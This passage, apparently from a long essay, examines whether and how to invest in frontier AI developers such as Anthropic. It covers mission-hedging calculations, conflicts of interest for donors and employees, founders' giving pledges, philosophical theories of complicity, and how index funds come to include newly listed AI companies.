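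The middle case of the break-even calculation for funding a developer assumes that 5% of new money goes to safety. In that case, the hedge increases overall risk only if a dollar of capabilities work adds more than about 27 times as much risk as a dollar of safety research removes. This also assumes that independent safety groups use money about as well as the developer's own safety team.

A private investment can do much more harm. If there is a 50% chance that nobody would replace the investor's money, the threshold falls from about 27 times to 2.8 times. If AI shares also return no more than the index on average, the threshold falls further, to about 1.1 times. An investor who thinks capabilities work is more dangerous than safety research is helpful would then do better with the index fund. Tallinn would say his case is closer to the five-cent one, since he is confident that others would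 have funded Anthropic. His first premise therefore matters more than the other two. The calculation also leaves out any help his name gave with recruitment.

### Selling in time

In a fast world, the investor may have little time to sell the shares, choose good projects and fund them. In the main example, AI shares beat the index fund only if the investor has at least a 57% chance of selling them in time in that world.

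Tallinn says he has had this problem, calling illiquidity a big constraint on his giving. He also says his policy does not work too well if powerful AI arrives very soon. This is awkward for his third premise, because he may be unable to donate in the scenarios where he thinks his donations matter most.

Anthropic's listing helps, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Jacob Coxon, who has promised to give away his OpenAI shares, may have to wait longer. OpenAI isn't expected to list before 2027, and insiders often have to wait six months after a listing to sell. Coxon told AFP that recursive self-improvement could lead to highly dangerous AI systems by the end of that year, The Standard reported, so he might get the money just as the danger he warns of arrives.

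Money also takes time to become useful. A safety group that receives $10 million may need a year to hire people and longer to train them. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If AI develops quickly, donations made in the last few months of its development might achieve very little.

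So an investor should usually sell before the shares reach their expected peak. Suppose they were certain to be able to sell in the fast world when the shares had doubled, and did so instead of waiting for them to triple. The expected good would fall from 475,000 to 325,000 units, which is still more than the index fund does. Waiting is better only if they have at least a two-thirds chance of being able to sell at the higher price and still put the money to use. A fixed schedule, such as selling a tenth of the original holding every three months, avoids having to guess when the peak will come. Donors can also give listed shares directly to a charity to sell.

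### What experiments show about conflicts of interest

Dai worried that owning shares would bias him, and experiments on other kinds of decisions give good reason for that worry. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff had asked for $100,000. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement.

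Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the evidence. In those pairs, the plaintiffs predicted about $18,600 more than the defendants. When people learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Both groups had the same evidence and the same reason to be accurate, so knowing their side seems to have changed how people read the evidence. An investor who wants a fair assessment of Anthropic should therefore write one before buying any shares.

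Professional training may not protect people from this. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) describes an experiment in which 139 auditors, with no money at stake, judged whether ambiguous accounts followed the rules. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for someone doing business with it.

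Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help much, and can even make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to estimate how much money was in a jar of coins. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. So did some of their advisers, but others earned more when the guesses were high.

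| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice more once they knew about the conflict, but not enough, so their estimates rose by $1.33. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, or because they felt the warning made exaggeration acceptable.

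The coin-jar experiment involved strangers with no reputation to protect, so the effect may be weaker among researchers who have to work together for years. Disclosure can also deter conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) found that advisers who had a choice were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure is therefore probably most useful before someone acquires the shares.

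### Donors with AI shares

Some safety advocates worry that a donor who owns AI shares will keep finding reasons not to sell yet and be reluctant to support a pause in AI development. If the donor gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, they can no longer profit personally. But one critic replied that few donors would be indifferent to having a billion dollars to give away, so donors would still want the shares to rise.

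In the main example, holding AI shares as a hedge remains the better choice unless the resulting bias makes the investor's donations about 41% less useful. If the shares return no more than the index on average, the threshold is 21%. A donor who gives slightly too much to projects that developers like and slightly too little to their critics could stay well below either threshold.

A donor who also influences public debate could do much more damage. If an AI investor persuaded a foundation not to fund a campaign that would have won compulsory safety testing, no plausible gain on $100,000 of shares would make up for the loss. The case for mission hedging is therefore weaker for donors with more influence over AI policy, and weakest for those who give public advice on it.

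Owning shares in AI companies can make an investor's statements more credible when they go against the investor's financial interest. An investor who calls for a pause that would cost them money has less reason to exaggerate the danger. But when an investor opposes a pause, outsiders can't easily tell whether they have thought it through or are protecting their shares, and the investor may not know either.

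### Employees with equity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a sharper version of this problem when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He wrote in his announcement that the technology companies like Anthropic are building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. One reader asked why he would accept shares in the company, since he might someday have to judge that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

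Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about whether to give them up. He valued being able to donate, but also security, freedom in his career and the ability to help his family. He also wondered what the general rule should be, because if only safety staff gave up equity, they would earn much less than their colleagues, and some good researchers might choose capabilities work instead.

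Another Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever thought about his shares when he argued internally for decisions that would cost the company money. A reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiments support the reader, since people who earned a bonus for accuracy still made biased predictions. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to believe him, but he believed his friends, his status and his wish not to upset people biased him far more than his shares did.

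He could be right, since an employee who sold every share would still spend each day with people who believe in the company's strategy. But a company can pay employees in cash instead of shares much more easily than it can change who their friends are, so the social pressure isn't a good reason to leave the financial conflict in place.

The case for removing this conflict of interest is strongest for the few people whose findings can stop a release. Suppose someone who tests for dangerous capabilities owns $10 million of shares, and a bad result would delay a model and lower the share price by 5%. Reporting it honestly would cost them $500,000. Anthropic could instead pay these people the full value of their equity in cash or in shares of a broad index fund, which would avoid the pay cut that worried Carlsmith. The conflict matters much less for an engineer who works on the billing system.

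Donation matching encourages generosity but also gives donors another reason to want a high share price. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. One employee said that relatively early staff could have up to half their equity matched three to one, while later staff could have up to a quarter matched one to one. If an early employee pledges $10 million of shares and the company adds $30 million, a 10% fall in the share price costs the charities $4 million. The employee will not profit personally from the pledged shares but may feel worse about the fall than they would have before making the pledge.

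Coxon's resignation showed that equity doesn't keep everyone quiet. His campaign for political limits on AI companies could also reduce the value of his OpenAI shares, which makes his warnings more believable. He didn't say which AI safety groups would receive the money from those shares. If he chooses groups that campaign for those limits, his donation will be worth most before they succeed.

### Safety groups funded by AI fortunes

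Charities could soon receive far more from AI fortunes than they have so far. KSL reported that Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $370 million a year, about nine times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed in 2024.

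Some of the groups that receive this money will also have to judge the companies it came from. Research on tobacco suggests the danger. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) looked at 106 reviews of the evidence. They found that 94% of the reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews.

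The industry's money didn't necessarily change 80% of the authors' minds, because tobacco companies could look for scientists who already agreed with them. AI donors could have a similar effect without telling anyone what to write. If Anthropic's staff mostly fund groups whose work they respect, a group that improves safety tests may grow quickly while one that wants Anthropic to close stays small, even if everyone involved is sincere. But many AI donors want to know about dangers, whereas tobacco companies wanted reassuring research, so the bias in AI safety research should be smaller.

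One writer who worries about this has suggested some signs to watch for within five years. One is that money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits. Another is that groups that recommend binding limits on developers grow more slowly than the rest. Slow growth would be ambiguous, since a group can also grow slowly because its work is poor. Governments, and foundations whose money doesn't come from AI, could prevent the problem by funding more of the developers' critics.

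Some organisations were reportedly afraid to sign the statement against Anthropic, which may be an early sign of this problem. A donor who wants honest criticism could promise several years of funding, so a group wouldn't lose money for publishing an unwelcome report. The group could also limit how much of its budget comes from any one company's shareholders.

### Which remedies work?

A blind trust, in which a trustee manages someone's assets without telling them what the trust owns, does little for a person who has just put $10 million of Anthropic shares into it. The person knows what the trust contains until the trustee has had time to sell. If the trustee sells everything and diversifies, that removes both the conflict of interest and the hedge. If the trustee has orders to keep the AI shares, the trust isn't blind, because the person still knows it owns them.

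Any mission hedge creates a conflict of interest. It works because the investor's ability to do good rises with the share price, but this also gives them a reason to want the price to rise. An investor can't remove the conflict completely and keep the hedge, but they can have someone who doesn't own the hedge judge the company.

The best way to do this is probably to give the shares irrevocably to a charity whose trustees decide when to sell and which groups to fund. The donor loses both the personal profit and the power to favour particular groups. They may still hope the fund grows, but that hope is probably weaker than the wish to control a large gift.

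Recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect one's own investments, works when those decisions are rare. A foundation's education officer who owns Anthropic shares can leave the room when the foundation discusses AI, but a head of AI safety with the same shares can't, because almost every grant they consider could affect the industry. The head of AI safety should sell early, even if that leaves them less to give away. They may direct hundreds of millions of dollars of other people's money, so unbiased judgement is worth more to their cause than the profits on their own shares.

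### The founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise to give away AI profits. They pledged 80% of their equity in the company, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Her estimate of nearly $80 billion is lower because it uses the share price from the last private round.

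The pledges don't commit the founders to AI safety. Amodei has presented his as an answer to the inequality AI could cause, and charities that fight extreme poverty or help animals also hope for money. Past promises by rich technologists also give some reason to doubt the pledges. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks the urgency people feel about AI could make these donors give faster. KSL also reported that at least one founder planned to donate within weeks of the listing.

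Even if all the founders keep their promises, they will have a large financial interest in the company. Each would keep about $4 billion of shares at the offer price and would gain $40 million from a 1% rise in that price.

Founders who gave away 98% of their shares would also keep their power. Sataua points out that a founder remains in the company that controls 50.1% of the votes as long as they keep 2% of the shares they held at the listing. With so little money at stake, these founders would find it easier to choose a costly pause, so someone worried about conflicts of interest would have reason to prefer them over founders who gave away nothing. Critics could still object that they would control a company they hardly owned.

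Separately, in *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Together with the founders' pledges and the staff matching scheme, this would dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

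The Fund has the same incentive as a mission hedge. Suppose Anthropic's value rises by 50% above the baseline and the board adds the extra 2%. The Fund then owns 7% of a company worth one and a half times as much, so its assets have grown by 110%. Tying the Fund's assets to Anthropic's value makes sense if AI's effects on society grow with that value, especially since Anthropic says the Fund might, for example, help displaced workers. It also gives everyone who cares about the Fund's work a reason to want Anthropic to grow.

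The Fund isn't a good reason to think investing in Anthropic pays for AI safety. Anthropic says it does its safety research inside the company because the research also has commercial value. The Fund's announced examples are donations to non-profits and payments to particular groups of people, though the non-profits could presumably include a safety group. Anthropic has also ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which stops the company from using the Fund to influence elections but also means the Fund can't pay for the political action Coxon thinks is necessary.

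The company will own the Fund completely, and it chose this structure over a charity so it could switch between different forms of giving. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reported that the company announced the plan a few weeks before it hoped to start marketing its shares, while it was trying to answer public concern about AI. The timing doesn't make the money less useful, but it is a reason to look closely at the terms.

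In October, Anthropic promised that in the coming months it would publish details of the Fund's governance and the valuations that would enlarge it. Investors could ask whether people outside the company will choose the grants, whether those people can fund Anthropic's critics, and whether they can sell the shares when they think the money is needed most.

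## Can it be wrong to hold the shares if selling them changes nothing?

A participant in the forum discussion *Ethical AI investments?* sold their shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They didn't expect the sale to affect the development of AI, but they didn't want to "invest in the end of humanity". Someone replied that buying a computer does more for Nvidia than owning its shares, because Nvidia profits from the computer directly. The same person still felt it was wrong to profit from actions that might destroy humanity, and thought consequentialism couldn't fully explain why.

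Consequentialism is the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. If selling $10,000 of shares changes nothing, a consequentialist can't object to keeping them. Under other moral theories, taking part in a wrong can itself be wrong, even when one person's part makes no difference.

### A small chance of a large effect

Some consequentialists reply that small acts do make a difference on average. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25, so that only one purchase in 25 leads him to order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 more chickens suffer, so the expected effect is one more chicken suffering. With crates of 100, the chance is 1 in 100 and the expected effect is the same.

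A shopper's chance of changing the order depends on the day's total sales, not on their place in the queue. If the shop sells 67 chickens, no customer could have changed the order by staying at home, since 66 sales would also have led to two new crates. If it sells 75, any one of the 75 customers could have prevented the third crate by staying at home.

The same reasoning can apply to a funding round. Suppose a developer will build one computing cluster for every full $1 billion it raises, and an investor who doesn't know the total so far declines to put in $10 million. If nobody replaces the money, the refusal has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a cluster, and so cuts the developer's expected spending by $10 million.

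Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that people usually know enough to put the chance much lower. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. Reasoning like Kagan's would give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that he is very unlikely to sell exactly 18,001, so one purchase has almost no expected effect.

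Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops sell their unsold meat to dog food makers, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land and budgets. A one-cent change in the price of beef would hardly affect their decisions.

Anthropic's offering was so heavily oversubscribed that an investor who cancelled a $10,000 order could be almost certain the company would still sell every share. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knows the day's total will be 67 chickens does no harm by buying one, apart from any influence on other shoppers. So Kagan and Budolfson disagree partly about how much people know. Budolfson's reasoning fits a popular public offering better, while Kagan's fits a young developer struggling to complete a funding round.

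Buffers can also make a whole group ineffective. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's restraint is pointless usually also apply to everyone who might join in. If all the investors who worry about AI could together withdraw only $5 billion of orders from an offering like Anthropic's, they would achieve no more than one of them would alone.

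Even a tiny effect could matter if AI might kill everyone. If an extra $100 billion of capabilities work adds one percentage point to the chance that eight billion people die, each dollar causes an average of 0.0008 expected deaths. If selling $10,000 of shares cuts the developer's capabilities spending by $100, the sale prevents 0.08 expected deaths, or one death for every 12 or 13 sales. If each sale cuts that spending by only one cent, preventing one death would take about 125,000 sales.

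An investor who takes these figures seriously could also keep the shares and give $100 to safety research. That would do more good than selling if a dollar spent on safety reduces risk by more than a dollar spent on capabilities increases it. So a consequentialist who thinks the developer does net harm has only a weak reason to sell listed shares.

### What would the developer be doing wrong?

A shareholder can be complicit only if the company is doing wrong, and the wrong is harder to identify in AI than in older targets of divestment. Cigarettes, used as intended, kill many smokers. Weapons are designed to kill, and people argue about which buyers have a right to them. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, may never cause a catastrophe. Its products help many people, and it says it is trying to prevent the harm its critics fear.

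People can wrong others without harming them. Someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. A developer might wrong people in the same way, by exposing them to a serious risk they never agreed to.

Shareholders also get a better deal than most of those at risk. They chose the investment, they collect the profit, and the law limits their losses to what they paid. If the developer causes more damage than it can pay for, other people bear the rest. *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?* (Schley, 2020) discusses critics of limited liability, who argue that company law wrongly protects shareholders from paying for such harm.

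A complete ban on imposing risk would be absurd, because it would forbid driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested allowing a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians also benefit from roads, and the law requires drivers to have licences and insurance.

AI would easily pass this test if its chance of killing everyone were one in a billion. If the chance is above 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic believes, a healthy 20-year-old would need an enormous benefit to justify the risk. Bostrom's calculation suggests that some people should accept a high risk for the chance of a much longer life, but people who would accept that risk for themselves have no right to accept it for others. Governments could approve the risk on everyone's behalf, though the laws in California and New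 York mainly require developers to explain their plans, not to get permission.

Experts disagree so widely about the risk that two reasonable investors can disagree about whether a developer is doing anything wrong. Each has to rely on their own honest estimate. An investor who puts the risk at 10% can't excuse a purchase by citing someone else's estimate of one in a million.

Even so, the objection about imposed risk applies mainly to the developer and to the investors who give it money. Someone who buys shares from another trader adds almost nothing to the risk. If they are doing wrong, it must be because of their relationship to the company.

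### Taking part in what a company does

Christopher Kutz developed his theory of complicity for harms that many people cause together, even though no single person makes a difference. Kutz (2000) writes in *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* that "Participation means implication". He thinks people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if the outcome would have been the same without them.

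A picnic shows what Kutz means by playing a part. If one friend brings wine and another brings cheese, both can say "we had a picnic", because each acted for the sake of the shared event. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes two of Kutz's more troubling cases. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use for weapons, but she tells herself that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks both are complicit, since their work makes sense only as part of the larger project. An engineer who handles billing at a frontier developer could offer the same excuse as Miriam, and the same reply would apply.

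Kutz is more lenient with shareholders. In a passage quoted in Smith (2014), *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, he says they have done nothing wrong by buying stock, but that if the company has an accident and can't compensate the victims, its shareholders should make up the difference in proportion to their holdings.

On Kutz's view, a shareholder could owe more than their shares were worth. Suppose an AI system causes $5 trillion of damage, and its developer can pay only $1 trillion. If the company had been worth $1.3 trillion, someone with $10,000 of its shares would owe about $31,000 of the remaining $4 trillion. Nobody could pay compensation after human extinction, so a shareholder who accepts Kutz's view and fears extinction should contribute to prevention now.

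Crowe argues in *Does Control Make a Difference?* that there is a moral case for making some shareholders liable for a company's wrongs, but not for imposing unlimited liability on all of them in proportion to their shares.

Smith's more basic objection is that most shareholders don't take part in the company at all. People who buy an index fund can't leave out one company, and members of a pension scheme may be unable to find out what it owns. Many traders follow price patterns or want to spread their risk. She suggests that fewer than a quarter of investors may try to evaluate a company's plans, and argues that the rest take part in the stock market rather than in each company whose shares they own.

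This defence is strong for someone who holds a broad fund, but weak for an investor who studied Anthropic's plan and bought its shares because they expected the plan to work. It is weakest for an early backer who negotiated terms with the founders and paid for the first models.

An investor could still claim to care only about the return. Pauer-Studer warns that people tend to describe their own role flatteringly, so she asks whether the description is coherent given what the organisation does. Someone who chose a frontier developer for its growth can't coherently claim to have nothing to do with its capabilities work, because the growth depends on that work.

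Lawson (2013) widens Kutz's principle to cover people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, whether or not they intend to further it. This makes it harder for an investor who has read a prospectus warning of existential risk to use indifference as an excuse. But the wider principle risks covering too many people. Customers who pay for a chatbot also know about the warnings, and their money reaches the company directly, so anyone who condemns small shareholders on this basis should condemn paying customers at least as strongly.

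### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which suits investors better than a yes-or-no judgement. Lepora (2017) defines it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to someone else's wrongdoing. How much blame contributors deserve depends on how close their contribution is to the wrong, how easily it can be reversed, how often they make it, how much they know and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

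Someone can contribute to harm without deserving much blame. *What is complicity?*, a summary of one account of the subject, gives the example of a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to the harm that others later do with it, but she doesn't take part in that harm and may not be blameworthy.

The no-difference objection seems to threaten this theory too, because if a developer would have raised the money anyway, it is hard to see what the investor contributed. Katz replies that a purchase can contribute to a harm even when the harm would have happened without it. For example, if two arsonists each start a fire big enough to destroy a house, neither makes a difference to whether it burns down, but both help to burn it. Similarly, an investor whose money buys chips has helped to buy them, even if ten other investors would have provided the money.

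Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* examines similar puzzles about environmental harm, where many people's purchases together do damage but one purchase more or less probably wouldn't change it. If a choice can matter as a means without making a difference by itself, refusing to invest might also count as helping to prevent a harm.

How much a shareholder contributes depends on how they bought the shares. Money from a new funding round goes to the developer, which may soon spend it on a training run that nobody can undo. Someone who buys shares from another investor contributes much less, only by supporting the share price, and can stop on any trading day. Someone who buys this way every month contributes more often than someone who bought once, but both contribute little.

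### Do good intentions make complicity better or worse?

Frontier developers say they know the danger and are trying to prevent it. An ambulance driver who speeds through a crowd is in a similar position. He doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he knows he might. His good purpose justifies the risk only if speeding is likely to save the patient and he has no safer route. If he is racing another ambulance to the same patient, the justification is much weaker.

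Anthropic can cite its intentions against the charge that it wants to do harm, but not against the charge of recklessness. It can't plead ignorance, because it has warned of the danger itself. Its best defence is that building advanced models is a reasonable way to reduce the danger, which depends on the disputed questions of how rivals respond and how much its safety research helps. If the company rejected an available safer strategy for commercial reasons, its own warnings make its conduct worse.

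The same standard applies to developers that say less about the danger. A company is negligent if it could have discovered a serious risk and didn't look for it. Otherwise developers could avoid blame by doing less safety research, and Anthropic would deserve more blame than xAI simply because it had learned more about the risks.

Investors are also responsible for what they themselves know. The optimism of Meta's managers doesn't excuse someone who fears AI and buys shares in the company. On Lepora and Goodin's approach, a person who invests to support safety research shares less of any wrongful purpose than one who is betting on the AI race. But they should check whether the company still pursues the purpose they wanted to support. If it drops the safeguards that persuaded them to invest and they keep buying new shares, their original intention does little to excuse them.

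### Enabling a wrong and profiting from it

William Irvine's *The Ethics of Investing* (1987) questions the simple rule that it is wrong to invest in a company that does wrong. Robert Larmer challenged Irvine in a reply ten years later. One problem with the rule is that it would condemn a shareholder who buys to reform the company. A narrower rule against enabling wrongdoing avoids this problem, but it forbids little beyond buying newly issued shares.

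In a 2008 book subtitled *Making Money or Making a Difference?*, Joakim Sandberg doubts that avoiding shares usually achieves much and favours more active ways of changing companies. His view fits the evidence on share prices better than the idea that every shareholder funds the company. But it leaves investors in Anthropic or Meta with little to do, because the founders can outvote them.

A shareholder who does nothing to enable a wrong may still profit from it. Smith argues that enjoying a tainted benefit puts a person in a continuing relationship with the wrongful act and makes them accountable for helping to put it right. Most people accept something like this about stolen goods. If someone inherits a painting and learns that their grandfather stole it, they should return it, even though they had no part in the theft.

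Selling the shares doesn't satisfy this principle. An investor who bought Anthropic at $83 and sold for reasons of conscience at $122 has made $39 a share, and that profit is as tainted as if they had kept the stock. They would have to give it away to deal with the taint. An owner who keeps the shares and donates every gain has done more in this respect than one who sells and keeps the money.

The principle is harder to apply to AI than to a stolen painting. Most of a developer's revenue comes from services such as writing software, which ordinarily harm nobody. The profit is tainted only if the company earned it by imposing an unjustified risk, and nobody can say which part was earned that way. There is also no single victim to repay, but donating to work that reduces the risk is a reasonable substitute, since everyone exposed to the risk would benefit.

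An investor with a small indirect holding who regards the gains as tainted can give them away at little cost, without selling the shares. If $1,000 of Alphabet stock includes about $40 of Anthropic, a 50% rise in Anthropic's value adds about $20 to give away.

### Integrity

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who needs work to support his family. A colleague offers to get him a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Most consequentialists would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

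George's choice closely resembles that of a safety-minded researcher with a job offer from a frontier developer. An investor faces a milder version. If they refuse the shares, someone keener may buy them, but neither of them will be building the models. Refusing also does less harm than it would in George's case, since the new owner of a few hundred shares won't make the company more dangerous.

The usual objection is that integrity can be self-indulgent, since one person avoids taking part in something they think is wrong while others suffer the consequences. In the main example of mission hedging, an investor who chose the index fund over AI shares gave up about 41% of the expected good their donations could have done. If those donations would have prevented deaths, the people who died might not have thought the investor's wish to feel consistent was a good enough reason for that choice.

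Integrity also requires different things of different people. Someone who has spent ten years campaigning against the AI race would act against the central project of their life by buying AI shares, while an investor who read one worrying article last week would not. Tallinn's project is to fund safety work, and buying AI shares may be consistent with that. So integrity is a good reason for some people to refuse the shares, but it doesn't show that everyone should.

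### What if everyone in this position did the same?

Many people who accept that one sale changes nothing still feel that they should act as they would want others to act. In *Ethical AI investments?*, one participant compared the excuse that a single investor makes no difference to voting for Hitler because one vote wouldn't decide the election. Another replied that such a vote gains the voter nothing, whereas shares may earn them a profit. That explains why a person might buy shares but not vote for Hitler, but it doesn't show that the excuse is any better when acting on it is profitable.

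Immanuel Kant argued that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. An investor's principle might be, "I will buy shares in a company that endangers everyone if I expect a profit and others would buy them anyway." Someone who fears the danger can't want everyone to follow this principle, because dangerous companies would then never lack money and each investor could use the others as an excuse.

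The result depends on how the investor describes the principle. "I will buy AI shares and give the profits to safety research" sounds much better, since safety groups would have far more money if everyone followed it. But unless the company pays large dividends, investors must sell their shares to have profits to donate. If they all tried to sell, they would find few buyers, and the price would collapse. The plan therefore relies on other people who want the shares for themselves. That makes it look uncomfortably like the false promises Kant condemned, which work only because most people keep their promises.

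But Kant's test doesn't clearly forbid every plan that relies on other people behaving differently. A person who shops on a Tuesday because the shops are quiet relies on others to shop at the weekend, and does nothing wrong. The test is most useful against an investor who admits that a boycott by everyone like them would work and thinks all of them should join, but makes an exception for themselves.

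Tallinn framed the question using functional decision theory (FDT), under which people choose as if they were deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. If two people reason identically, neither can hold and expect the other to sell. Tallinn says he uses the term casually, to mean thinking about policies for people in similar positions instead of single acts.

Linking people's choices in this way gives an altruist who counts everyone's losses no stronger reason to sell. Suppose 1,000 investors reason so similarly that they will all sell or all hold, and each sale of $10,000 cuts a developer's spending by $100. If they all sell, they cut its spending by $100,000, but they also give up 1,000 times as much as one of them would by selling alone.

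The link matters when the effect has a threshold. Suppose a funding round will fail only if it loses at least $10 million of orders. One investor who withdraws $10,000 has no effect, but the round fails if 1,000 investors each withdraw that much. Under FDT, it could then be right for each of them to withdraw, even though ordinary reasoning about individual effects would not support it. This argument would still not help against Anthropic's offering, where the buffer was hundreds of billions of dollars.

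Wei Dai, whose refusal Tallinn had cited, doubts that FDT applies to human investors, because people differ in their attitudes to risk, their moral beliefs and their judgement of other people's intentions. He suspects that the group whose choices are truly linked to one person's is tiny and consists mostly of copies of that person in other possible universes. He relies on standard game theory and common-sense ethics instead.

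The two men's decisions support his doubt. Tallinn thinks that he and Dai plausibly belong to the same group for this purpose, yet one accepted Anthropic's invitation and the other declined. Another participant in their discussion pointed out that someone who refuses only because of FDT can't expect others to follow unless they also believe in FDT, which would exclude nearly all investors.

Policy reasoning is more convincing for institutions because they actually make policies. A university's investment committee should judge an exclusion rule by all the purchases it would prevent, and it doesn't need an unusual theory of choice to justify doing so.

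### How the verdicts compare

The table applies to an investor who believes a developer is exposing people to an unjustified risk. Most of the objections do not apply to an investor who rightly rejects that belief.

| View | New funding round | Listed shares bought from another investor | Broad fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results | Wrong if the money would be hard to replace | A weak reason not to buy, which a modest donation can outweigh | Almost no objection |
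| Joining a collective act | Complicit, especially as an early backer | Arguably complicit if they chose the company for its plans | Probably not complicit |
| Degrees of contribution | A direct contribution that is hard to undo | A slight contribution that they can end by selling | Slighter still |
| Enabling wrongdoing | Wrong | Usually acceptable | Usually acceptable |
| Tainted profit | Give away the gain | Give away the gain, even after selling | Give away the small part that comes from the developer |
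| Integrity | Refuse if it betrays a serious commitment | The same, though the investor is less involved | Rarely a betrayal |
| Imposed risk | Wrong to pay for the risk | Adds almost no risk | Adds almost no risk |
| Kant's test | Refuse if they want others like them to refuse | The same, if a general refusal would achieve something | Hard to condemn if the saver has no practical alternative |
| Linked choices (FDT) | Refuse if enough similar investors would do the same and stop the round | Little reason to refuse | Very little reason to refuse |

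## What can savers in index funds and pension trustees do?

People who save through an index fund don't choose whether it invests in a frontier developer. The firm that compiles the index decides when a company qualifies, and the fund then has to buy its shares. Savers can respond by changing funds. Pension trustees can also change the index, exclude a company or put pressure on it from outside.

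### How an index fund comes to own a new company

Several index providers now let a very large company into their indexes within days of its listing. Some introduced these rules only recently, and SpaceX used them after it listed in June, according to Vanguard's *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing*. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) explains how the rules would apply to Anthropic.

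| Index | Main condition for a very large new company | When Anthropic joins |
|---|---|---|
| Total-market indexes | About five trading days | Expected in the last week of November 2026 |
| Russell 1000 | Fast entry available | Due on 14 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | About 15 trading days, if it ranks in the top 40 | 21 December |
| S&P 500 | Twelve months of trading, and profits | Late 2027 at the earliest |

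Vanguard wrote before the listing, so its dates for total-market funds are forecasts. Nasdaq has confirmed its own date, as The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reported.

The S&P 500 is the main exception. A company must wait 12 months after listing to join, and must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. Global Finance reported that S&P was considering changes to its index rules around the time of SpaceX's listing, but the 12-month wait remains. FitzGerald (2026), in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*, points out that Anthropic's losses could keep it out for longer than a year.

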